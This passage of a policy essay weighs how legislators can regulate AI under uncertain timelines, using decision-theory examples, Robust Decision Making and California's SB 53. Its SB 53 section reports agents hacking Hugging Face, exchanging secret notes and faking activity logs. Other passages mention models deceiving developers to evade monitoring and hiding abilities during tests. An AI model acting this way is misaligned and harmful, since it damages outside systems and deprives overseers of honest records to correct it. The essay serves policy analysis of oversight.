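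It was also lucky, because AI might have found weaknesses in the replacements, and in one case it already had. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No working system depended on HAWK, but anyone who had adopted it early would have had to migrate twice. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that if AI is going to become good at breaking codes, it is best for that to happen while experts are still choosing the new ones.

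The NSA therefore asks for cryptographic agility, which means building systems that let their owners change algorithms later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls agility the real measure of readiness. Some services also combine an old algorithm with a new one, so an attacker has to break both. These precautions help whichever algorithm fails, so sceptics about quantum computers have as much reason to want them as anyone else.

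### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

Mosca's inequality fits one part of AI policy rather well. Suppose a government needs five years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. There are no old secrets to protect, so *x* is zero, and the government should start now unless it can rule out general AI for the next five years. Many people who doubt general AI would hesitate to rule it out for that long and might accept a small testing office as a precaution.

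For some AI decisions, *x* is not zero. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy. If engineers later find a way to make the old model dangerous, nobody can recall those copies, just as nobody can recall an encrypted message that a spy has stored. A legislator deciding whether to restrict such releases therefore has to consider what people could do with the model years later.

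The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to the remedy. Post-quantum algorithms do the same job as the ones they replace, so most users won't notice the change. Nobody can replace a powerful AI model with one that is equally useful and certain to stay under control. Experts also know fairly precisely what a quantum computer would have to do to break today's encryption, but they disagree about what would count as general AI.

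Scientists could tell when they were approaching the 14-day limit because every embryo reaches day 12 before day 14. AI abilities don't arrive in a fixed order, so legislators may get no such warning. They can measure the computing power used in training almost as easily as they can count days, but it is much less closely tied to danger. British embryo researchers also need a licence, so the regulator knows where they work. Most governments have no similar record of AI developers.

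Countries could wait to amend the Vienna convention because automated cars couldn't affect anyone else until they appeared on public roads. The last amendment took effect 18 months after it was formally circulated, and years of discussion came before that. A developer could use a general AI internally for that long before most governments knew it existed.

### The danger of hindsight

Anyone who picks historical cases already knows how they ended. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* chooses its examples to illustrate how rules fail, so they can't show how often rules fail. Winter and Bullock think the US government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight than the Audio Home Recording Act. An advocate of early regulation could compare the same hands-off treatment with the 14-day limit and draw the opposite lesson.

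The four cases are also biased towards laws that people remember. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies. No scientist has credibly reported cloning one, so there has been little occasion to enforce the bans, and hardly anyone cites them as a triumph or a mistake. There may be many more laws like this, and including them would make writing rules early look less harmful than the famous failures suggest.

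A fairer study would list every law that a few legislatures passed for an expected technology over, say, 30 years, before checking what happened to them. Without such a list, nobody can say whether these laws usually fail. Legislators can still copy a technique from a single case if they understand why it worked. For example, a hospital that can easily change its encryption is better prepared for a broken algorithm, regardless of how many other laws have failed.

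## How can legislators choose without agreed probabilities?

Legislators have to choose between very different AI laws while disagreeing about how likely general AI is, whereas a hospital using Mosca's inequality only has to decide when to start replacing its encryption. Decision theory offers legislators several ways to choose, and these can favour different laws even when everyone accepts the same facts.

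### A worked example

Suppose a legislature is considering four policies. It could pass no new law. It could make developers report on their most capable models and hire experts to read the reports. It could add a conditional rule that imposes stricter duties once a model shows dangerous abilities in a test. Or it could introduce licensing now, requiring permission to train any of the most capable models.

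The table uses invented numbers to show the loss from each policy in three futures. A loss counts everything that goes badly, including paperwork, abandoned projects and harm to people, so lower numbers are better.

| Policy (invented losses) | General AI never arrives | It arrives in decades | It arrives soon | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Reporting and state expertise | 3 | 8 | 65 | 65 |
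| Those plus conditional duties | 5 | 6 | 45 | 45 |
| Licensing now | 40 | 35 | 20 | 40 |

Licensing loses 40 if general AI never arrives, because it needlessly holds back useful systems. It loses 20 if general AI arrives soon, because no licensing office catches everything. Reporting alone loses 65 in that case, because officials can see the danger but need another law before they can do much about it.

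### Expected value

The standard method is to weight each loss by its probability and choose the policy with the lowest total. If *L*(*a*, *s*) is the loss from policy *a* in future *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of that future, the expected loss is

$$E(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,L(a,s)$$

A legislator might put the chances of "never", "decades" and "soon" at 50%, 30% and 20%. Conditional duties then have an expected loss of 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 45 = 13.3. The expected loss is 16.9 for reporting, 26 for no new law and 34.5 for licensing, so this legislator should vote for conditional duties.

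A colleague with different probabilities may get a different answer. We can see how much this matters by leaving out "decades" and letting *p* be the probability of "soon".

| Policy | Expected loss | Best when the chance of "soon" is |
|---|---|---|
| No new law | 100*p* | below about 8% |
| Reporting and state expertise | 3 + 62*p* | about 8% to 9% |
| Those plus conditional duties | 5 + 40*p* | about 9% to 58% |
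| Licensing now | 40 − 20*p* | above about 58% |

One legislator might put the chance of "soon" at 15% and another at 50%, but on these losses they should vote the same way. They only need to agree that the chance is between 9% and 58%. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, recommend using probabilities this way, to find how far they would have to change before the conclusion changes.

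The calculation assumes that the choice of law doesn't affect when general AI arrives. Licensing might delay it, which would make *p* lower for licensing than for the other policies. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that forecasts usually give the chance of an event without showing how a particular decision would change it.

### Maximin and the precautionary principle

A legislator who refuses to estimate probabilities can compare the worst that might happen under each policy and choose the one whose worst loss is smallest:

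$$\min_a \max_s L(a,s)$$

This rule is called maximin because it maximises the minimum gain when outcomes are written as gains. In the example, licensing has the smallest worst loss, at 40, so a legislator following maximin would choose it.

Maximin favours licensing by only a small margin. If licensing lost 46 rather than 40 in a world without general AI, maximin would favour conditional duties instead. The rule also gives no weight to the fact that licensing loses by far the most in two of the three futures. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, finds that maximin decisions are often too conservative.

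Maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case, is a strict form of the precautionary principle, which holds that a government may act against a serious possible harm before anyone has established how likely it is. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) makes the legal case for applying maximin to AI. Governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. Tokson argues that when a new technology carries more than a trivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should follow maximin rather than wait for better numbers.

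*AI Snake Oil*, the newsletter of Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Tokson also thinks estimates of extinction risk have some basis, because forecasters can break the risk into parts that have precedents and multiply their probabilities. The parts are the development of an extremely capable AI, a failure to align it with human goals, and the extinction of a displaced species.

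That shows the risk isn't zero, but not how large it is. Estimates of 90%, 80% and 70% for the three parts multiply to about 50%, while estimates of 20%, 10% and 5% multiply to 0.1%. Tokson also says a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, so "majority" is generous.

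Maximin has a more basic problem with extinction. If no available law can rule it out, every policy has the same worst case, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one over another. Tokson also accepts that regulation could be wrong if its likely harm to innovation outweighed its benefits. That is sensible, but it requires weighing likely harms against benefits, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

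Howell (2024) makes the opposing case in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Howell argues that rules based on managing risks cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns how to use AI. Howell therefore prefers rules for specific uses over general ones. Howell is right about unforeseeable harms, but people have already foreseen some of the worst harms, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, and a law can address those.

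### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future:

$$R(a,s) = L(a,s) - \min_{a'} L(a',s)$$

If general AI arrives soon, licensing is the best policy, with a loss of 20. Conditional duties would have a loss of 45, so their regret is 25. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician L. J. Savage discussed around 1950, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

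| Policy | Regret if never | Regret if decades | Regret if soon | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | 0 | 14 | 80 | 80 |
| Reporting and state expertise | 3 | 2 | 45 | 45 |
| Those plus conditional duties | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Licensing now | 40 | 29 | 0 | 40 |

Minimax regret favours conditional duties because they are never very far from the best policy, although they are the best only if general AI takes decades. Lempert and colleagues describe regret as the judgement of people in the future, who, roughly like voters judging a politician who guessed wrong, compare what happened with what perfect foresight would have achieved.

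Regret can also be measured as a percentage of the best available outcome. Missing the best outcome by $100 matters more if that outcome was worth $200 than if it was worth $1,000,000.

Minimax regret can favor strong action. Researchers have applied it in climate policy, which has working models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across many versions of the economy and the climate, and allowing for errors in the models led to faster cuts. The study averages over uncertain numbers within each version, but uses regret across versions because experts have no strong consensus on how probable each one is. A committee writing AI rules could do the same, using expected value where it has reasonable statistics and regret where its members can't agree on the probabilities.

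### What happens if the trigger fails

Conditional duties do well in the example because they begin when they are needed. But a model might hide its abilities during the test, or its developer might never submit it. Suppose the trigger fails, so that conditional duties lose 100 instead of 45 if general AI arrives soon.

When "never" and "soon" are the only scenarios considered, conditional duties now have an expected loss of 5 + 95*p*, while reporting has a lower expected loss at every probability, 3 + 62*p*. The largest regret from conditional duties rises to 80. Licensing is the minimax regret choice, with a largest regret of 40.

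The loss of 100 assumes that officials trust the trigger so much that they ignore the reports this policy also requires. That may seem too high, since reporting alone loses 65, but the conclusions would be the same if the failed trigger left the loss at 65. Reporting alone would still be better unless "soon" were certain, because it would lose the same amount in that future and less in the other. Minimax regret would still favour licensing.

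An imperfect trigger can still be worth having. If the chance of "soon" is 30%, conditional duties have a lower expected loss than reporting as long as the trigger works at least 72% of the time. If the chance is 10%, the trigger has to work 96% of the time, because the extra burden is more likely to be wasted. A legislature that can't test its trigger takes a considerable risk, even if it has judged the odds of general AI correctly.

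### Does preparing too little cost more?

In the example, the common argument that preparing too little is far worse than preparing too much is true of only some policies.

| Step | Extra loss if general AI never arrives | Loss avoided if it arrives soon |
|---|---|---|
| From no new law to reporting | 3 | 35 |
| From reporting to conditional duties | 2 | 20 |
| From conditional duties to licensing | 35 | 25 |

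The first two steps are worth taking even if the probability of "soon" is low. Licensing adds more loss if general AI is not coming soon than it avoids if it is, so it is justified only if that probability is fairly high. The case for reporting is therefore not enough to justify licensing.

Sarma and colleagues argue for preparing early because trained staff and testing facilities would still be useful if transformative AI didn't arrive until 2050. But they also warn that regulation has hidden burdens and that money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. They want officials to separate investments that are useful whatever the date from policies that depend on it. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if powerful AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if it isn't.

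They make an exception for security, where they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They note that defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. But a contingency plan costs much less than sending a fleet, so the comparison supports building the capacity to test models, which is what Sarma and colleagues have in mind, much more than it supports immediate licensing. Winter and Bullock argue similarly for the programme they call radical optionality.

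### Planning over a broad range of dates

Legislators can also keep using probabilities but spread them over many years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave everyone very unsure about when transformative AI will arrive. He uses the term to mean AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

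People known for short timelines are often just as unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually every cognitive task. But he gives only a 27% chance that this happens by then, and a 10% chance that it takes until after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that nobody knows when it will happen, and calls that a fairly good summary.

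Ord warns against two mistakes. A minister who hears that many arrival dates for general AI are credible might pick the most convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because it probably won't. Or the minister might wait for the uncertainty to clear and be left with only hurried responses. Ord wants governments to give early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it.

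Slow projects also keep much of their value. Ord sees a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. The same reasoning applies to a university course for AI inspectors. Ord adds that the leading companies and technologies may be quite different by 2035, which is a reason not to write a law around today's firms.

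In the worked example, Ord and Kokotajlo could vote the same way. If "soon" means by 2030, Kokotajlo would put the probability at about 50% and Ord at slightly under 20%, though they are forecasting different things. Conditional duties have the lowest expected loss at both probabilities. But if "soon" meant by January 2033, Kokotajlo's probability would be 63%, and licensing would have the lowest expected loss at that figure. A committee should therefore agree on what "soon" means before it discusses the probability.

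Ord's range gives only a 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century or never comes. A sceptic who thinks it impossible will still object, because they have no reason to accept the other 90%, however widely Ord spreads it.

### Regulating while learning

A legislature can also allow a technology in a few areas, see what happens, and then allow it in more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents an economic model of how quickly this should happen.

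In the model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and nobody knows in advance. If disaster strikes, some of the sectors that switched can't go back. A sector should switch once its yearly gain *G* exceeds the expected loss:

$$G > \mu \times \lambda \times \eta \times D$$

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind. If it is, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, η is the chance that the sector can't go back, and *D* is the total future loss if it can't.

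Every year without a disaster is mildly good news, so μ falls. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is 50%. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch first and the most dangerous ones last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year.

If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years, longer than a slower-improving one takes. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when the future benefits are enormous, waiting a few years gives up only a small part of them. The model's formula still implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster technology earlier, after about 9 years compared with about 18 for the slower one. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman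 (2024), states that faster improvement slows adoption only if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

Companies would adopt the technology faster than is optimal in the model, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes on using the technology, and a rule that keeps it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. That rule partly resembles Howell's preference for regulating specific uses, although Howell is much more sceptical of precaution.

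The model is better as an argument for gradual adoption than as a timetable. It assumes that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, so waiting always provides information. If people discover the dangers of AI mainly by using it, they may learn little from a long wait. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this limitation and the huge uncertainty about the numbers. The starting probability of 20%, for example, is double an expert survey's median estimate of existential risk. Someone sure there will be no disaster would see 18 years without adoption as entirely wasted.

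### How Robust Decision Making works

Robust Decision Making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, begins with policies and looks for ways they could fail. Its users don't have to agree on a forecast first. An analysis needs four ingredients: the policies under consideration, the uncertain facts outside the government's control, a model of how policies and facts produce results, and the standards by which different people would judge those results. It then goes through a cycle:

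1. **Propose.** The participants suggest a policy, such as reporting plus conditional duties.
2. **Run.** A computer works out how the policy would do in a very large number of futures. If five facts are uncertain and each could take ten values, there are 10^5 = 100,000 futures. For an AI law, these facts might include how soon dangerous abilities appear, how much it costs to train a dangerous model, and how often safety tests miss something.
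3. **Find the failures.** The computer searches for the futures in which the policy has high regret, and for what they have in common. It might find that the policy fails mainly when dangerous abilities appear within two years and the testing office has not finished hiring.
4. **Revise.** The participants change the policy, perhaps by paying for the office before the law takes effect, and run it again.

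They stop revising the policy when the remaining failures seem unlikely enough, or too expensive to remove. They end up with a policy and a description of the conditions that would make it fail. People who disagree about general AI can still use that description to argue about specific conditions, such as whether an office could hire its staff in two years.

Lempert and colleagues applied the method to economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They first tested fixed strategies, such as "Stay the Course" and "Crash Effort", and found none robust. They then tested strategies with environmental targets and searched for the futures in which those failed. The most successful, "Safety Valve", relaxed its target if meeting it became too expensive. They described the worst case for this strategy as well.

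Participants using this method still have to judge which failures they can accept, and Lempert and colleagues say that choice is partly moral and political. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, suggests that this family of methods could repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. That seems optimistic for a subject as divisive as AI, though a shared list of failures would at least give people something specific to discuss.

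### Has anyone used it for AI?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have taken an AI law through the full cycle, though several people have recommended doing so.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) both recommend Robust Decision Making, though neither runs a model. Mengesha proposes the method as an alternative to policies that depend on contested forecasts. He also proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would record what they would do in specified emergencies, so that officials could compare the plans and spot gaps before a crisis. *Capability-Based Planning* recommends the method for choosing which emergency capabilities to pay for, and warns that without such a process governments tend to react to whichever risk is in the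 news.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used generative AI to rewrite and evaluate many scenarios in order to compare policies. This method can cover many more futures than a committee could write, but the results depend on a language model's estimate of what a policy would do. Robust Decision Making instead puts its assumptions about cause and effect in a model that critics can inspect and change.

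RAND has also had people act out AI crises. Girven reports 52 sessions of its "Day After AGI" exercise, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. Each session used one of nine scenarios. These exercises show where officials hesitate, which a computer model probably would not. But nine scenarios are far too few to search for the conditions in which a law fails.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. The main obstacle is probably a lack of knowledge, since a modern computer can easily run a simple model 100,000 times. Climate researchers have spent decades building and criticising models of how emissions affect temperature, but nobody has a comparable model of how a reporting duty affects the chance of an AI disaster. A first attempt would have to rely on guesses, but it could still show which guesses matter most.

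### Who chooses the futures and the losses?

All these methods depend on what people put into them. If the legislature in the example left out "soon", the largest regret from reporting would be only 3, and minimax regret would favour reporting over conditional duties. Lempert and colleagues concede that any small set of scenarios is ultimately arbitrary. Considering thousands of futures helps, but somebody still has to decide which facts can vary and by how much. In the online discussion *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a defender of these methods accepts the same objection and replies that relevant scenarios can be selected using available methods and some judgement calls.

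Participants can also manipulate the result by adding an option that nobody supports. Suppose a supporter of licensing proposes a fifth policy, a complete halt to AI development, with losses of 90, 80 and 0. A halt becomes the best policy if general AI arrives soon, so the largest regret from conditional duties rises from 25 to 45, while the largest regret from licensing stays at 40. Minimax regret now selects licensing.

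Lempert and colleagues list several faults that Savage recognised in the rule. It gives a view the same importance however many people hold it, and participants can influence the outcome by misstating their beliefs. It can also be too sensitive to unlikely disasters.

Adding a fifth policy doesn't change how expected value ranks the others, because their expected losses stay the same. But expected value is just as vulnerable to invented losses. As a partial remedy, legislators could publish the table and let opponents fill it in. Sceptics could estimate the losses for a world without general AI, and people who expect it soon could estimate the losses if they are right. If the same policy comes out best with both sets of numbers, the choice is fairly secure.

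If it doesn't, the table shows what the two sides disagree about. To win under minimax regret in the original example, licensing would have to lose less than 25 if general AI never arrived and less than 31 if it took decades. The two sides could then look for evidence on what licensing has cost in other industries, such as medicines or aviation, which is an easier question than when general AI will arrive.

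### Can a small chance of catastrophe justify any expense?

Suppose human extinction counts as a loss of 1,000,000 points, and licensing reduces its probability by one in 10,000. The expected benefit is 100 points, which is more than the loss from licensing in any future in the table. A law with twice the loss would also pass this test. If the possible catastrophe is large enough, expected value can justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues see this danger in the argument about unequal losses.

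The calculation depends on knowing that the law reduces the risk. Licensing might instead delay the tools that defenders need, or move development to a country with weaker safeguards. If it raised the probability of extinction by one in 10,000, the same arithmetic would count 100 points against it. Tiny probabilities are therefore a poor basis for a law unless there is some evidence about whether it would raise or lower the risk. A test that finds dangerous abilities before release would fairly clearly lower it, but the effect of one country's ban on AI research is much harder to predict.

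Minimax regret doesn't solve this problem. Savage recommended it as a rule of thumb for when some policy keeps the largest loss acceptably small. If every policy leaves some chance of extinction, that condition doesn't hold.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* suggests a more practical approach of choosing measures that are valuable in many futures and adding *cheap* protection against the worst ones. A legislature could decide what "cheap" means by setting a budget for protection against AI catastrophes before it considers any particular measure, much as it sets a defence budget without putting a price on losing a war. Supporters of a new testing laboratory would then have to show that it protects people better than other uses of the same money, rather than just mention extinction.

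## Which measures are worth having however AI develops?

A legislature that has set a budget for protection against AI catastrophes still has to decide how to spend it. Winter and Bullock think several measures would be worth funding in almost any future. Under their strategy, radical optionality, governments would hold back from strict AI rules for now and spend heavily on being able to write good ones later. Someone who thinks general AI is impossible will want to know what these measures would do about fraud, cyberattacks and faulty products.

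### The case for radical optionality

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
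4. Governments take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Anyone who accepts all four assumptions will find it hard to object to preparing. A sceptic rejects the first, and in a shorter version of the argument Bullock (2026) doesn't try to persuade people who are certain that such AI won't arrive in their lifetimes. But the other three partly hold without the first. Models that find unknown software flaws already have military uses, and experts who understand those models are hard to hire whether or not general AI comes next.

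The measures are fairly modest. Companies would publish their safety policies and privately send more sensitive details to a federal agency. Auditors would later check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. The law would protect employees who warned the government about a serious danger. Governments would share test results with allies, recruit more experts than they need today, and set security standards to stop spies from stealing model weights. Congress would let states regulate AI until it had a federal rule to replace theirs.

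Winter and Bullock would pay for such measures even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. They argue that, with an invention this important, the remaining 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost "a thousand times over".

That is a very strong claim. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working. For its expected benefit to be a thousand times its cost, success would have to be worth $20 trillion (0.05 × $20 trillion = $1 trillion), roughly two thirds of what the American economy produces in a year. AI's importance doesn't show that a programme would be worth so much, because a reporting office might improve the government's decisions only slightly even if AI transformed everything else. But the programme would break even if success were worth $20 billion, and a good one might be worth that much.

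Governments would use political capital as well as money. Winter and Bullock want them to use it almost as freely as money, but note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. An AI law might take the place of another bill.

### What would the measures do if general AI never came?

Winter and Bullock concede too much when they say that most of their programme would be redundant if progress stalled, because some of those measures would still be useful. If progress had stopped for good in December 2026, criminals would still have models that write convincing fraudulent messages and find flaws in software. Hospitals would still buy AI products that make mistakes. A government would still need to hear about these problems and employ people who understood them.

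Whistleblower protection is the measure most clearly worth having even without general AI. Winter and Bullock compare it to the Federal Railroad Safety Act, which protects people who report hazardous conditions on the railways and which Congress could pass without predicting the future of trains. They favour a similar federal bill for AI, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, which would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if their company has broken no law. Such a law might lead to some frivolous lawsuits and make it easier for employees to leave with trade secrets, but it would require very little of an honest company.

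The value of a testing office depends on what it tests. Staff who can measure how well a model breaks into a bank's network are useful however AI develops, but work on forecasting when AI will take over AI research would be much less useful if that never happened.

The case for extra security for model weights is less clear. Without general AI, the public would gain less from paying for it, because companies already have a commercial reason to protect their secrets and many capable models are free to download. But if general AI is close, the theft of the first such system could be disastrous.

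| Measure | If general AI never arrives | If it arrives within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals faulty products and new kinds of attack | Gives warning, but stops nothing by itself |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes dangers that companies hide | Works almost at once |
| Government testing staff | Useful for cyberattack and product safety | Valuable, but hard to hire in time |
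| Sharing test results with allies | Helps against criminals who work across borders | Helps if secure channels already exist |
| Security for model weights | Mostly protects trade secrets | Could be vital |
| Forecasts of automated AI research | Mostly wasted | Valuable if someone can act on them |

A sceptic could accept most of this list but would want to spend much less on it. How much less depends on what the sceptic doubts. Someone who rules out only general AI may still expect narrow systems to have large effects, so they have less reason to cut the budget than someone who expects all AI progress to level off.

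### Policies that suit every timeline

Sarma and colleagues at RAND sort policies by how much their value depends on when transformative AI arrives. They recommend some investments regardless of the date: technical experts in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and forums where countries can coordinate. They expect these investments to last because institution-building doesn't depend on a particular design of AI.

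If a policy depends on when general AI might arrive, as strict near-term safety requirements do, they want officials to say so openly and reconsider the policy as evidence comes in.

Sarma and colleagues call the recommended investments robust across scenarios, but every scenario they name has general AI arriving, whether in 2030, in 2050, or through a completely different kind of technology. Most of the investments would still be worthwhile if it never arrived, for the reasons in the table, but better forecasting would be worth much less.

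Some parts of a policy can depend on how soon AI advances while others don't. Sarma and colleagues, for example, want governments to set up support for workers early and expand it only after observed job losses. A good system of unemployment insurance is useful in any recession, but doubling the payments because AI is replacing office workers makes sense only if that is happening. Legislators who disagree about AI could therefore vote together for the system and argue later about when to expand it. They would still need another plan for the fastest scenarios, in which Sarma and colleagues warn that there may be too few new jobs for retraining to help.

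### What SB 53 requires

California has already put several of these measures into law. SB 53, which took its final form in September 2025, covers developers of models above a set level of training compute, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue of more than $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, contains four main duties:

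- A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
- When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.
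- Any covered developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

The summaries of internal use cover models that a rule triggered by public release would miss. The law also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

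These duties cost large companies little. According to the legislature's own findings, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that, across the states, the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The penalties are small too. A large developer can pay at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in that group.

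The whistleblower rules are stronger than the fines. A covered employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But few people qualify, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Employees outside the safety teams must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports that a company has broken the law.

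### The incident that nobody had to report

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face less than a year after SB 53 became law. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret notes, and 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs. Many supporters of SB 53 had this kind of event in mind, but at a hearing on 10 August a state emergency official said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

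That could happen because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a spy copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

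The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. This category exempts tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so it is doubtful whether the exemption applied. The deception must also clearly increase catastrophic risk, and the state may have decided that this deception did not.

So a law meant to produce evidence did not require a report on one of the most informative incidents of its first year. The public learned about the incident because OpenAI chose to disclose it and gave access to outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI limited the researchers to 18 days of events, although it had detected irregular activity much earlier, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

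A duty to report near misses involving AI would be useful even if general AI never arrived, since an ordinary program that breaks into another company's computers is also a problem. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to teach them enough. The duty would create more paperwork, and the state would have to decide which events were serious enough to report.

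In a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They find that in the law's first year some hypothetical dangers became documented ones, and New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks. They call SB 53 a critical first step and want stronger outside evaluation and a response to AI that can fully automate AI research. One of the writers has since joined the office that receives SB 53 reports and another has joined Anthropic, so the study is well informed but not entirely detached.

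It is harder to tell whether companies obey the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but these will contain little information if very few incidents qualify.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that disclosure is not enough for catastrophic risks, because SB 53 makes companies reveal what they intend to do without requiring anyone to verify that they can do it. The analysis scores SB 53 against principles it was not written to meet, but the OpenAI case supports the main criticism. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws also require developers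 to report incidents without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence the developers must keep. Requiring developers to preserve activity logs would be cheap, and investigators would need those logs after any serious failure.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want public safety to depend less on keeping capable models away from people who would misuse them and more on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They and Bommasani call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

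Their example is phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a polite message about an unpaid invoice can't tell whether the person asking is an accountant or a thief, but an email provider can see that the same message went to 50,000 strangers and links to a suspicious website. The provider's filter also works whether a person, a simple program or a very capable model wrote the message.

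Resilience is therefore clearly worth having even if general AI is never built. Repaired software, tested backups and bank checks on unusual payments all help against ordinary criminals. They would also help if general AI arrived soon, because an AI that escaped its developer's control would find fewer computers it could break into. But they might not be enough against a system that discovered new weaknesses faster than people could repair them.

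The main drawback of resilience is that there would always be something else to strengthen. A reporting duty for a handful of AI companies is cheap, whereas replacing old software in every hospital could cost billions. Legislators would have to choose what to strengthen first, and could reasonably begin with the systems criminals already attack most.

Narayanan and Kapoor have very different expectations about AI from Winter and Bullock, but their proposals overlap a good deal. Both pairs want more transparency from developers, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. Their agreement is better evidence that these measures are robust than any claim by one side alone. They agree less about securing model weights, which matters much less if similar models are soon available to everyone.

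### Is existing law enough?

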